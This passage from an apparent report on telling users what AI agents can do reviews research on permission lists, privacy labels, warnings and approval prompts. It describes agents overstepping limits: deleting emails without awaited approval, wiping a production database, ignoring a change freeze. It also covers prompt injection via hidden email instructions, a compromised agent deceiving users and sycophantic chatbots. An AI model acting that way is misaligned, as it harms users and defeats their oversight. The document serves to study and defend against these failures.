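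Meta's rule covers prompt injection but not an agent's own mistakes. An assistant that reads only trusted content could still send medical results to the wrong contact named Maria.

Combining access to several apps can also expose data without an attack. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out that an agent linking several consumer apps could reveal payment details and appointment histories that no single app could reach. The agent could also infer an illness or money trouble from data it gathered for unrelated tasks.

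### One permission for many acts

The permission "Send email" covers both a lunch invitation and medical results, and "Use your saved card" covers both one pack of printer paper and 50 purchases of $99. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

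Users differ on which acts they consider harmful, so a developer can't sort acts into harmless and harmful for everyone. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share those details. A disclosure therefore needs enough detail for users to judge their own case.

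### What Android users understood

Phone apps had the same problem before agents did. In the early 2010s, Android's app store listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and users could only accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones.

Only about 17% of people in each study looked at the permissions when they installed an app. In the lab study, 42% didn't know the permissions list existed.

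The online survey also asked people what particular permissions allowed an app to do. They answered 21% of the questions correctly, and only 2.6% of them got all three of their questions right. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. At least one correct choice appeared in 53% of the answers, so many people knew roughly what a permission was about but not exactly what it allowed.

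The layout caused many of the errors. Each permission appeared in small type under a large category heading, and people seemed to rely on the heading. The permission to place phone calls came under "Services that cost you money", and about 32% of respondents thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, almost as many as the 35% who correctly chose phone calls. In the lab, one participant saw the heading "Personal Information" above the permission to read contacts and concluded that the app could get his passwords.

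Felt and colleagues asked the lab participants whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Eleven of the 21 whose app didn't have that permission thought it could, and three of the four whose app did have it thought it couldn't. To rule out text messages, a reader had to know that Android had a separate permission for sending them, one of 134. An agent's disclosure should therefore mention important things that the agent can't do.

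Felt and colleagues recommend that permission warnings describe risks instead of resources. For example, "full Internet access" could become "use your data plan". They didn't test the new wording, but their results show that the old wording failed because some participants understood every word of a permission and still couldn't tell what it meant for their phone.

### Privacy labels and misread terms

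In 2009, Kelley, Bresee, Cranor and Reeder proposed a privacy "nutrition label", a short summary of how a company uses people's data, modeled on food labels. Cranor (2012) explained that a standard format helps people find answers and compare companies, while standard terms help them learn the vocabulary. The label links to the details.

*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009) compared three ways of presenting privacy policies. People answered questions faster with standardized formats than with ordinary prose, but they were less accurate with layered policies, which put a short summary before the full text. Privacy Finder, a standardized format, improved accuracy on the harder questions. Better readability scores didn't lead to better answers, so a readability formula can't replace testing.

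Apple made privacy labels mandatory for iPhone apps in December 2020, and Google did the same for Android apps in July 2022. Zhang, Feng and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022) and found that the labels had a confusing structure, unfamiliar terms and no connection to permission settings.

In *User Understandings of Technical Terms in App Privacy Labels*, Keswani, Walker and colleagues (2025) first asked 46 people to explain or sort the terms on one of the two labels. They then gave 383 Americans multiple-choice questions about 27 terms that many in the first group had misunderstood.

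| Term | What it means on the label | Correct answers | A common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Info (Apple) | Data such as ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and biometrics | 4.7% | Includes names, phone numbers and addresses (74.9%) |
| Device ID (Apple) | An identifier unique to one device | 9.6% | Includes information that doesn't identify the device, such as its model (75.5%) |
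| App Interactions (Google) | How a user interacts with the app | 19.0% | How apps interact with each other (40.8%) |
| Developer Communications (Google) | Using data to send news or notifications about the app or its developer | 29.5% | Using data to improve the app (29.8%) |
| Data Used to Track You (Apple) | Data used for targeted advertising or sold to data brokers | 40.9% | Any online tracking (37.3%) |

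The researchers chose these terms because people had trouble with them, so the percentages don't describe the labels as a whole. Nearly everyone in the first group understood "Name" and "Photos".

Participants understood narrower terms more often. Only 8.3% of the iPhone users in the first group understood "Sensitive Info", but most of the Android users understood "Race and Ethnicity", "Sexual Orientation" and "Political or Religious Beliefs", which Google's label lists separately. Participants also understood "In-app Search History" more often than "Search History". At least two-thirds of participants understood 40 of the 47 Android terms they had to define, compared with 21 of 41 Apple terms. The two groups had only 22 and 24 people, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap.

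Users can understand a plain term but miss its exceptions. Most people understood the general meaning of "Data Shared", but 21 of 22 wrongly thought that apps had to report data they gave to governments in response to legal requests.

The word "other" was especially confusing. Almost half of respondents (45.7%) thought "Other App Performance Data" included data about other apps. Readers also can't tell what "other" excludes unless they know the full list of categories, so "Other tools" would be a poor line in an agent's disclosure. "Agent communications" would be as ambiguous as "Developer Communications", because it could mean emails the agent reads, emails it sends or messages to its developer. A full sentence such as "The assistant sends emails from your address" makes clear who does what.

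### What agent skill files leave out

Some agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for particular jobs. The agent follows the instructions in each skill's SKILL.md file, and people read the file to decide whether the skill suits them. Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, searched the SKILL.md files of 878 cybersecurity skills for four kinds of information.

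| Information in the file | Share of files |
|---|---|
| What the skill relies on, such as input files and tools | 92.1% |
| What output it produces | 63.0% |
| Its limits | 51.4% |
| An example | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

If the four kinds of information occurred independently, about 5.7% of the files would contain all four. The actual share is less than half of that, so there is no sign of a careful minority of authors who routinely include everything.

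Wen used an automatic search to count textual cues, such as headings containing "Limitation" or "Example", and didn't check the results by hand or test any readers. The search would count a file with a useless sentence under the heading "Limitations", and might miss a file that explained its limits in unusual words. The percentages are therefore rough estimates of how often authors offer information that could help, and provide little evidence of how many users understand it.

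Wen also examined six skills that look for signs of an attack in network records. Only one showed a sample of its output, and a user could have worked out a simple first test from that skill's file alone. For the other five, a user would have had to search the code for details such as the right command or the fields in the output.

An example could help the assistant's users in the same way: "If you write 'Reorder printer paper', the assistant chooses a shop and places the order. You see the price after it has paid." But as Wen points out, examples can also mislead by making a product seem to cover more than it does. The printer paper example would not prompt users to think about medical results.

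### Checking the text against the software

A disclosure also has to match what the software can do. Description-to-permission fidelity is how well a product's description explains the software's access. Researchers first measured it for Android apps. Wen describes WHYPER, a 2013 tool that searched an app's description for text explaining why the app needed a sensitive permission. A wallpaper app that could read the user's contacts would fail this check unless its description explained why. In 2014, another tool, AutoCog, extended the approach to 45,811 apps.

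Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, made a similar comparison for agent tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The AI model chooses a tool by reading its description and can't see the code behind it. Shi and colleagues call a description inconsistent if either of these conditions holds:

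claimed functions ≠ actual functions

actual effects ⊄ disclosed effects

The symbol ⊄ means that at least one actual effect is not disclosed. In one illustration, a tool's description mentions only looking up the weather. The code does that, but it also has undisclosed effects. It saves the city in a history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

The researchers used an AI model to compare each description with its code. Such models tend to give the answer a question suggests, so the researchers asked once whether the description and code matched and once whether they conflicted, and used a third prompt to settle disagreements between the answers. They found inconsistencies in 9.93% of 19,200 descriptions from 2,214 MCP servers.

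Many of these descriptions overstated what the code could do, which may waste a user's time without putting their data at risk. A mismatch also does no harm if the agent never runs the code or reads the text involved. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) makes this point about skills.

The example developer can check its disclosure by confirming that the text covers every permission the software has and that a technical block enforces every "can't" in the text. The statement "The assistant can't delete emails" would be false if the assistant's email permission allowed it to delete messages and the developer had only instructed the AI model never to do so.

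Instructions do not reliably limit what an agent does. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which an AI security researcher at Meta told her agent, OpenClaw, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails from her inbox anyway. The example developer should either remove the agent's permission to delete or disclose it.

A disclosure also shouldn't mention limits that users can't set. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found no way to define permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The developer of such an agent couldn't truthfully write "It only visits sites you allow."

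### A sentence pattern for tool access

A permission is easier to judge if its description states the action, the object it affects, the limit and whether the user can undo the action. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether they could undo an action as well as whether they had allowed it.

A typical permission line reads "Full access to your email account". For the example assistant, the pattern turns this into:

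"The assistant can read every email in your account, including password reset emails. It can send emails from your address to anyone, without showing them to you first. You can't take back an email after it goes out."

The autonomy statement already covers most of "Use your saved card", including the $100 limit and refunds, so the developer only has to add:

"The assistant pays with your saved card, and there is no limit on the number of purchases."

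If the developer adds a weekly limit, that figure should replace the second half of the sentence.

The pattern describes one permission at a time, so the disclosure also needs a sentence about the risk from combined permissions: "Someone could hide instructions in an email or web page that make the assistant send out your private emails or buy things you don't want." If the developer has removed the permission to delete emails and the software can't access the user's files, the disclosure can also include: "The assistant can't delete emails or open files on your computer."

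This wording is based on the errors people made with Android permissions and privacy labels, but no study has tested it on agent users. It is also much longer than the two lines it replaces.

### Long lists and layered notices

Many users won't read a list this long. Felt and colleagues saw no one read the detailed explanations behind Android's permissions. McDonald and colleagues cite a study in which 26% of people read privacy policies, and researchers believe the share is far lower outside the laboratory. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if consumers have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. They want companies that offer agents in high-stakes areas to have a legal duty to act in their users' interests.

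A layered notice, which gives everyone a short statement and puts the details behind a link, is only a partial solution. Android's permission page had three layers (headings, labels and detailed explanations), and many people misread the permissions because they relied on the headings. Participants in McDonald and colleagues' study also gave less accurate answers with layered policies. The first layer therefore has to give a correct impression to people who read nothing else.

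Headings such as "Email" and "Payments" would fail that test. The example assistant's first layer could instead read: "The assistant can read all your email, send emails as you, and buy things for up to $100 each, all without asking. A hostile email or web page could trick it into misusing this access." The full sentences can go in the second layer, next to the settings that change each permission. The third layer can list the technical permissions.

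The detailed layers are useful even if few people open them. In Felt and colleagues' lab study, 20% of participants had paid attention to permissions and understood them reasonably well, and 24% had learned about permissions from reviews or news reports. In the online survey, 71% of respondents had looked at reviews before installing their last app. A reviewer who reads the full list can therefore warn many users who don't read it.

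## Warning users about known failure modes

A user who has read the example assistant's disclosure so far knows that the assistant can email anyone without asking and that about 1 in 100 tasks goes wrong, but not which tasks to worry about. Most AI products address this with a single sentence such as "AI can make mistakes".

A specific warning describes the failure, the situation in which it tends to happen, and a remedy. For an email assistant, it might read: "If two of your contacts have the same first name, the assistant may email the wrong one. Type the full email address." Users can work out from this whether the risk applies to them and how to avoid it, which they can't do from a generic warning.

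### What a generic warning adds

Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a May 2025 survey by Google and the Ad Council, an American nonprofit that runs public service campaigns. Of the 1,503 respondents, who were representative of the US population, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never.

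Respondents also read sample notices and highlighted the words they liked or disliked. In one notice, the ratio of likes to dislikes was 1.5 for "but AI can make mistakes" and 4.0 for "Verify the results". Some respondents wanted more detail. One wrote, "I would like to know how they want us to double check", and another wanted to know how often AI is wrong.

The researchers advise developers to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to give clear advice on checking. But their survey measured which wording people liked, not what they understood by either phrase or whether "Verify the results" led anyone to verify anything. A developer who chose wording by popularity would probably cut the bad news first. Three of the five researchers also work at Google, which sells generative AI and has an interest in how such warnings read. The researchers also recommend telling users that the models keep improving,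 because respondents liked phrases such as "constantly improving". Such phrases don't describe the current risk and may lower users' estimate of it.

Advice to check the output also suits chatbots better than agents. A chatbot's user can check an answer before relying on it, but the example assistant's user can check an email only after the assistant has sent it.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a generic warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three patients whose symptoms fitted two diseases. After choosing one disease, they read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other, and could then change their answer. For one group, the feedback came with a prominent notice that read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the notice and 15.3% without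 it.

The notice had little room to reduce reliance, because the students mostly ignored ChatGPT anyway. The result is also imprecise, with a 95% interval that ranges from half the odds of a change to more than double. Because the cases were ambiguous by design, the trial can't show whether the students were wrong to ignore the advice.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people deal with false answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In an experiment with 400 people, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced reliance on wrong advice in some settings, but it generally didn't help people rely on the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors and rely on the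 system appropriately in three kinds of task (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). This is good evidence for specific warnings, but there is little other evidence for them.

Companies may keep the generic warning for legal protection, but Blanchard and colleagues doubt that it offers much. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

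### Correcting a wrong expectation

A disclosure is more useful when readers expect the wrong thing. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) showed this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. The 545 participants each read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it.

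The researchers created three AI advisors, which were right about one, two or three of the five transcripts. Only some participants learned their advisor's accuracy before deciding whether to switch. The last two columns show how much participants' accuracy changed after they saw the AI's guesses.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in accuracy, hidden | Change in accuracy, disclosed |
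|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

Participants who didn't know their advisor's accuracy expected it to be about 60%, whichever advisor they had. Disclosure made people more careful with the two worse advisors but made almost no difference with the best one, which was as accurate as they had assumed. A generic warning such as "AI can make mistakes" couldn't have had this selective effect, because it is true of all three advisors.

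The disclosed accuracy described the same transcripts that participants were looking at. A real developer can't be this precise, because it can't know how the assistant will do on a user's next five tasks. Disclosure also didn't remove the bad advisor's influence. People who knew that the advisor was right only 20% of the time still switched to its guess in 14% of transcripts, although picking a contestant at random would have been right 33% of the time.

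### Labels on a chatbot that flatters

Knowing about a flaw may protect users even less when the flaw is pleasant. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified.

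A control group saw no label, while the other three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The basic banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The sycophancy banner also identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest banner also warned that such flattery had proved harmful to users' relationships and well-being.

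The basic banner had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The table gives the effects of the other two as Cohen's d, the difference from the control group's average, measured in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Sycophancy banner | Strongest banner |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
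| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Even the largest of these effects (d = −0.18) is small. A random person who saw the banner would trust the chatbot less than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect.

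Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them, and that such labels may give a false sense of protection. For people's belief that they were in the right, the contrast is less clear than this conclusion suggests. An effect of −0.09 is hardly smaller than −0.11, and its 95% interval extends to −0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers chose in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The banners may have slightly weakened that belief, but the experiment could not confirm it. The evidence is firmer for the strongest banner's effect on repairing the relationship, where the interval rules out any improvement larger than 0.09.

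The researchers suggest that people may discount the chatbot but not its advice because flattery works through feelings. The banners didn't change how understood and cared for people felt. They cite earlier research in which flattery affected people who knew it was insincere. People may also accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them.

Users can also learn from the banner that the chatbot may be too kind, but not how much this has affected its response about a particular argument with their sister, so they don't know how far to correct for it.

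A longer warning can lower trust further. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu et al., 2026) compared, among 500 participants, a generic disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of using AI for health information. The cards reduced trust more than the disclaimer did (d = −0.45), and cards about health risks reduced it more than cards about AI in general. But overall, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence rose only among participants who already knew more about AI, and those who knew less lost more trust.

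The comparison also favored the cards because participants had to spend at least five seconds on each one and rate its importance, while the group with the generic disclaimer skipped this stage. Few people setting up an email assistant would put up with those requirements. The study measured how confident people felt about their decisions, not whether the decisions were right.

### Whether admitting errors raises trust

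Some developers may worry that a frank warning will backfire by making the product seem honest and therefore reliable. Todkar calls this a "transparency paradox" in *The Transparency Trap* (2026). In this exploratory study by a student, 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice, with or without disclaimers. One participant commented that the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

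The evidence for the paradox is weak because it comes from comments like this one rather than a measured rise in trust. Paragraphs about AI received the lowest trust ratings of the three subjects tested, 3.84 out of 5. The study's measure of disclaimers' influence is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 from people who saw one at the top of the page.

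The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues offers better but still weak support. People whose introduction exposed the AI's limitations rated their trust in individual predictions higher (0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1) than people who saw no examples did (0.67).

But that introduction also included two example predictions, one confident and one unconfident. People who saw both kinds of example without the limitation gave a rating of 0.71, which didn't differ significantly from either 0.67 or 0.73. Most of the increase may have come from seeing how the system worked rather than from reading about the limitation.

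It is also unclear how much the disclosure improved calibration, the match between people's trust and the AI's performance. The researchers measured performance in six ways, and calibration differed significantly between the limitation group and the group without examples for only three of them. On average, the introductions explained about 3% of the variation in calibration, while the set of 15 cases a person happened to see explained about 31%.

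Ventura and colleagues conclude that hands-on experience mattered more than the introduction. But part of the gap arises because most of the performance measures depended on the cases a person saw, so calibration would differ between sets of cases even if everyone's trust were identical. For trust itself, the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions added 5.4%.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that people learn from errors they see. In the experiment, 577 people used an AI that made mistakes in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew, and those who saw more errors used it less. The example assistant's users will learn much more slowly, because its error rate is a tenth of the lowest one in the experiment and a misdirected email is harder to spot than a faulty diagram.

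On balance, a developer needn't hide a failure for fear that admitting it will make users too trusting. The sycophancy banners and the health cards were tested in much larger experiments than Todkar's, and both lowered trust.

### Failures that users can't detect

Training doesn't reliably protect people from errors that look plausible. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. One group got error-free suggestions. The other got suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors, and it scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since 20 hours of training didn't prevent this, a one-sentence warning under an input box probably won't either.

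Of the 890 people who described their checking habits in the Google and Ad Council survey, 99 said they check if a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that these users may not check when errors are hard to detect.

The example assistant makes errors that are hard to notice. When it emails the wrong Maria, the sent folder shows a message to Maria, as the user expects. A warning about the trigger, two contacts with the same name, can still help here, while "Watch out for mistakes" can't. The user can see that they have two Marias before writing the request and can type the full address without having to notice an error.

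Hidden instructions in an email are worse because the user can't see them and often can't see what they made the assistant do. The remedy has to limit the damage even if the user doesn't notice the attack. For example, the user can make the assistant show every email before sending it. If no such remedy exists, a warning can still help people decide whether to use the agent, but the developer shouldn't present the warning as a safeguard.

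### Choosing which failures to name

The 12 failure modes that Wang and colleagues identified are a useful checklist. The first five in the table occur while the agent is working, the next four concern what happens once something has gone wrong, and the last three develop over time. A single incident can involve several modes. The examples and the last column apply the list to the example assistant.

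| Failure mode | Incidents (of 695) | What it could look like | Where the developer should deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 88 | Maria thinks the user wrote the email personally | A line in the email |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | A summary gives a delivery date without a source | A link next to the date |
| Limited visibility | 38 | The user can't see which emails are about to go out | A list of pending actions |
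| Insufficient control | 81 | The user writes "Don't order anything this week", and the assistant orders paper | Failure statement, unless software enforces the instruction |
| Boundary violation | 261 | The user asks what a printer costs, and the assistant buys it | Failure statement, if tests find it |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | Nobody notices that an email went to the wrong Maria | Failure statement |
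| No timely intervention | 60 | The order goes through before the user can press Stop | Autonomy statement |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | The user presses Stop, and the assistant carries on | A repair before release |
| No effective repair | 42 | The user can't take back an email | Autonomy statement |
| Accumulated behavioral drift | 56 | The assistant gradually stops following the user's preferences | Failure statement, if long tests find it |
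| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | Access granted for one trip remains on for months | Permissions that expire |
| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | The user no longer looks at what the assistant has sent | A regular summary to review |

The statement should include a failure if knowing about it would change what the user does, unless the developer can simply fix it. For example, if a Stop button doesn't stop the assistant, the developer should repair it before releasing the product, not release it with a warning.

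Some failures mainly affect people who never see the disclosure. In one incident, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. A warning to the agent's user would not have reached that person. For the same reason, a notice that an AI wrote an email belongs in the email, where the recipient can read it.

To rank the failures by frequency, the developer should use its own tests rather than incident counts, which cover only reported cases. Incident reports are better for finding failures that the tests left out. For example, one coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds, using an access token that the company had issued for managing web domains. A developer who reads about that incident might check what else its own agent's tokens allow.

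Incidents also show which remedies don't work. For example, the freeze on changes didn't stop Replit's agent. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent treats a prohibition in a prompt as one request among others, not as a boundary it can't cross. A failure statement should therefore direct users to a setting that software enforces, rather than suggest telling the agent to be careful.

### The example assistant's failure statement

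To find triggers, the developer has to look at what the failed tasks have in common. Suppose it reviews the 20 failures in its 2,000 test tasks and finds this pattern:

| Type of task | Test tasks | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, and two contacts have the same first name | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Other email | 1,500 | 2 | 0.13% |
| Shopping, and the request leaves out the size, model or quantity | 120 | 9 | 7.5% |
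| Other shopping | 280 | 3 | 1.1% |

The trigger makes a misdirected email about 45 times as likely. A user with 16 email tasks a week can expect about four misdirected messages a year on average, but only about one if no two of their contacts have the same first name. A single rate for everyone would overstate the risk for users whose contacts all have different first names and understate it for users with many contacts who share one.

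These rates are rough. The 95% interval for the 6% runs from about 2% to 13%, and a pattern found by searching through past failures may be partly coincidence. The developer should confirm the triggers with new test tasks and test the remedies too, because the advice to type a full email address will give users false confidence if the assistant sometimes ignores the address.

The failure statement could then read:

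"If two of your contacts have the same first name, the assistant may email the wrong one. This happened in 6 of 100 test tasks of this kind. To avoid this, you can type the full email address."

If you leave out the size, model or quantity, the assistant may buy the wrong item. This happened in 9 of 120 test tasks that left out one of these details. It helps to name the exact product and amount.

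The assistant may ignore a limit that you only type in a message. Use the settings to limit what it can spend.

Hidden instructions in an email or web page can make the assistant send out your private emails or buy things, and you may not notice. You can reduce this risk by choosing 'Show me every email first' and by setting the purchase limit to $0, which makes the assistant ask before it buys anything.

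The assistant can make other mistakes and won't always tell you. Look through your sent emails and orders once a week."

The fourth paragraph uses the word "reduce" because the settings don't block every route. The assistant could still leak private text through a web address.

The last paragraph is close to the generic warning, but without it, readers could take the four named failures for a complete list. Checking the sent folder weekly won't bring back an email, but it may reveal a wrong order while the shop still accepts returns. Users will still miss some errors, including emails to the wrong Maria if the folder shows only first names, so the developer should make it show full addresses.

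No study has tested a statement like this with users of an agent. The case for it rests on Cabrera, Perer and Hong's descriptions of AI failures, on the lie-detection experiment and on the poor results of generic warnings.

A developer with room for only one line under the input box could replace "AI can make mistakes" with "Type full email addresses. The assistant can mix up people with the same first name." This line covers only one failure, and users will soon stop noticing it, but they can follow its advice before they press Send.

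## Timing, repetition and too many warnings

A user who gives the example assistant 20 tasks a week would see the line about full email addresses about 1,000 times a year. Only 100 of the developer's 2,000 test tasks involved two contacts with the same first name, so the line would be irrelevant about 950 of those 1,000 times. People learn to ignore messages like that. This loss of attention through repetition is called habituation, and it can make even a well-written disclosure ineffective.

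Users hardly become habituated to a notice that they read once, before use. But someone who reads in January that the assistant can spend $100 without asking may have forgotten by June. A prompt at the moment of action appears while the user can still stop the purchase, but it looks like all the other prompts, so the user may stop paying attention to it.

### Browser warnings

Web browsers had this problem long before agents did. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Depending on the browser, people continued past 9% to 23% of warnings about malware and phishing. They continued past 33.0% of warnings that the browser couldn't verify a website's identity in Firefox, and 70.2% in Chrome.

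People don't ignore every warning. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, but harmless sites with faulty settings triggered many of the identity warnings. Firefox also remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. That may explain part of the gap between the browsers, but Firefox also required three clicks to continue, while Chrome required one.

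In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks and found that they obeyed warnings much less over time. The decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. An agent's developer could vary its warnings in the same way, but this would not fix warnings that are irrelevant to the user.

### How carefully people answer an agent's prompts

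*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests from agents. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 people interviewed for the study said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

Anthropic's figures suggest that people overestimate how careful they are. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic page, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

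Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions by a coding agent would have needed a person's approval. A second AI reviewed those 720 actions instead and rejected seven. If it judged correctly, a person would have had to answer about 100 prompts for each one worth refusing.

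In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. It replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to support a switch to automated review, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. The drop from 17% to 5% is still consistent with habituation. The 17% also means that five in six testers approved the command before they had seen many prompts. Repetition makes the problem worse, but many people can't judge a technical command in the first place.

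Users of the same agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans may need more correction than commands do, but a plan also describes the work in terms of what the user wants, which is easier to judge than a line of code.

Even attentive users can miss an attack. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that few of their 303 participants noticed a compromised agent deceiving them.

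Too many prompts can also lead users to switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of its coding agent's users have skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A disclosure that relies on prompts no longer reaches those users, though they may still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often.

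### Rules that users write in advance

If people answer prompts badly, a developer might ask them to decide in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

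One group approved or denied every action. In another group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
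|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| AI model, then user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They differed significantly from the people who approved every action, but their difference from the automated review group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added 19 people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

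Participants mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a person approved them. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without stopping any necessary one.

It is unclear why people who saw fewer prompts approved more of the bad ones. They saw only the actions that their own rules had sent to them, so their decisions weren't quite the same as those of the other groups. The study also took about 11 minutes and involved no real money. But the result is evidence against the idea that people will answer carefully if a developer asks them less often.

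Choosing "Ask" protects only users who will later say no, so it can be less cautious than it looks. Yan suggests that the settings page estimate how often a rule will require a decision. For the example assistant, the option could read "Show me every email first (about 16 times a week)".

A developer also shouldn't loosen the rules, for example by raising a user's spending limit, just because the user keeps clicking "Allow". *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a lasting preference.

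### What a prompt should show

Prompts can also fail because they leave out the fact that matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt gives them a reason to refuse.

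The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
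| The same facts, organized around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

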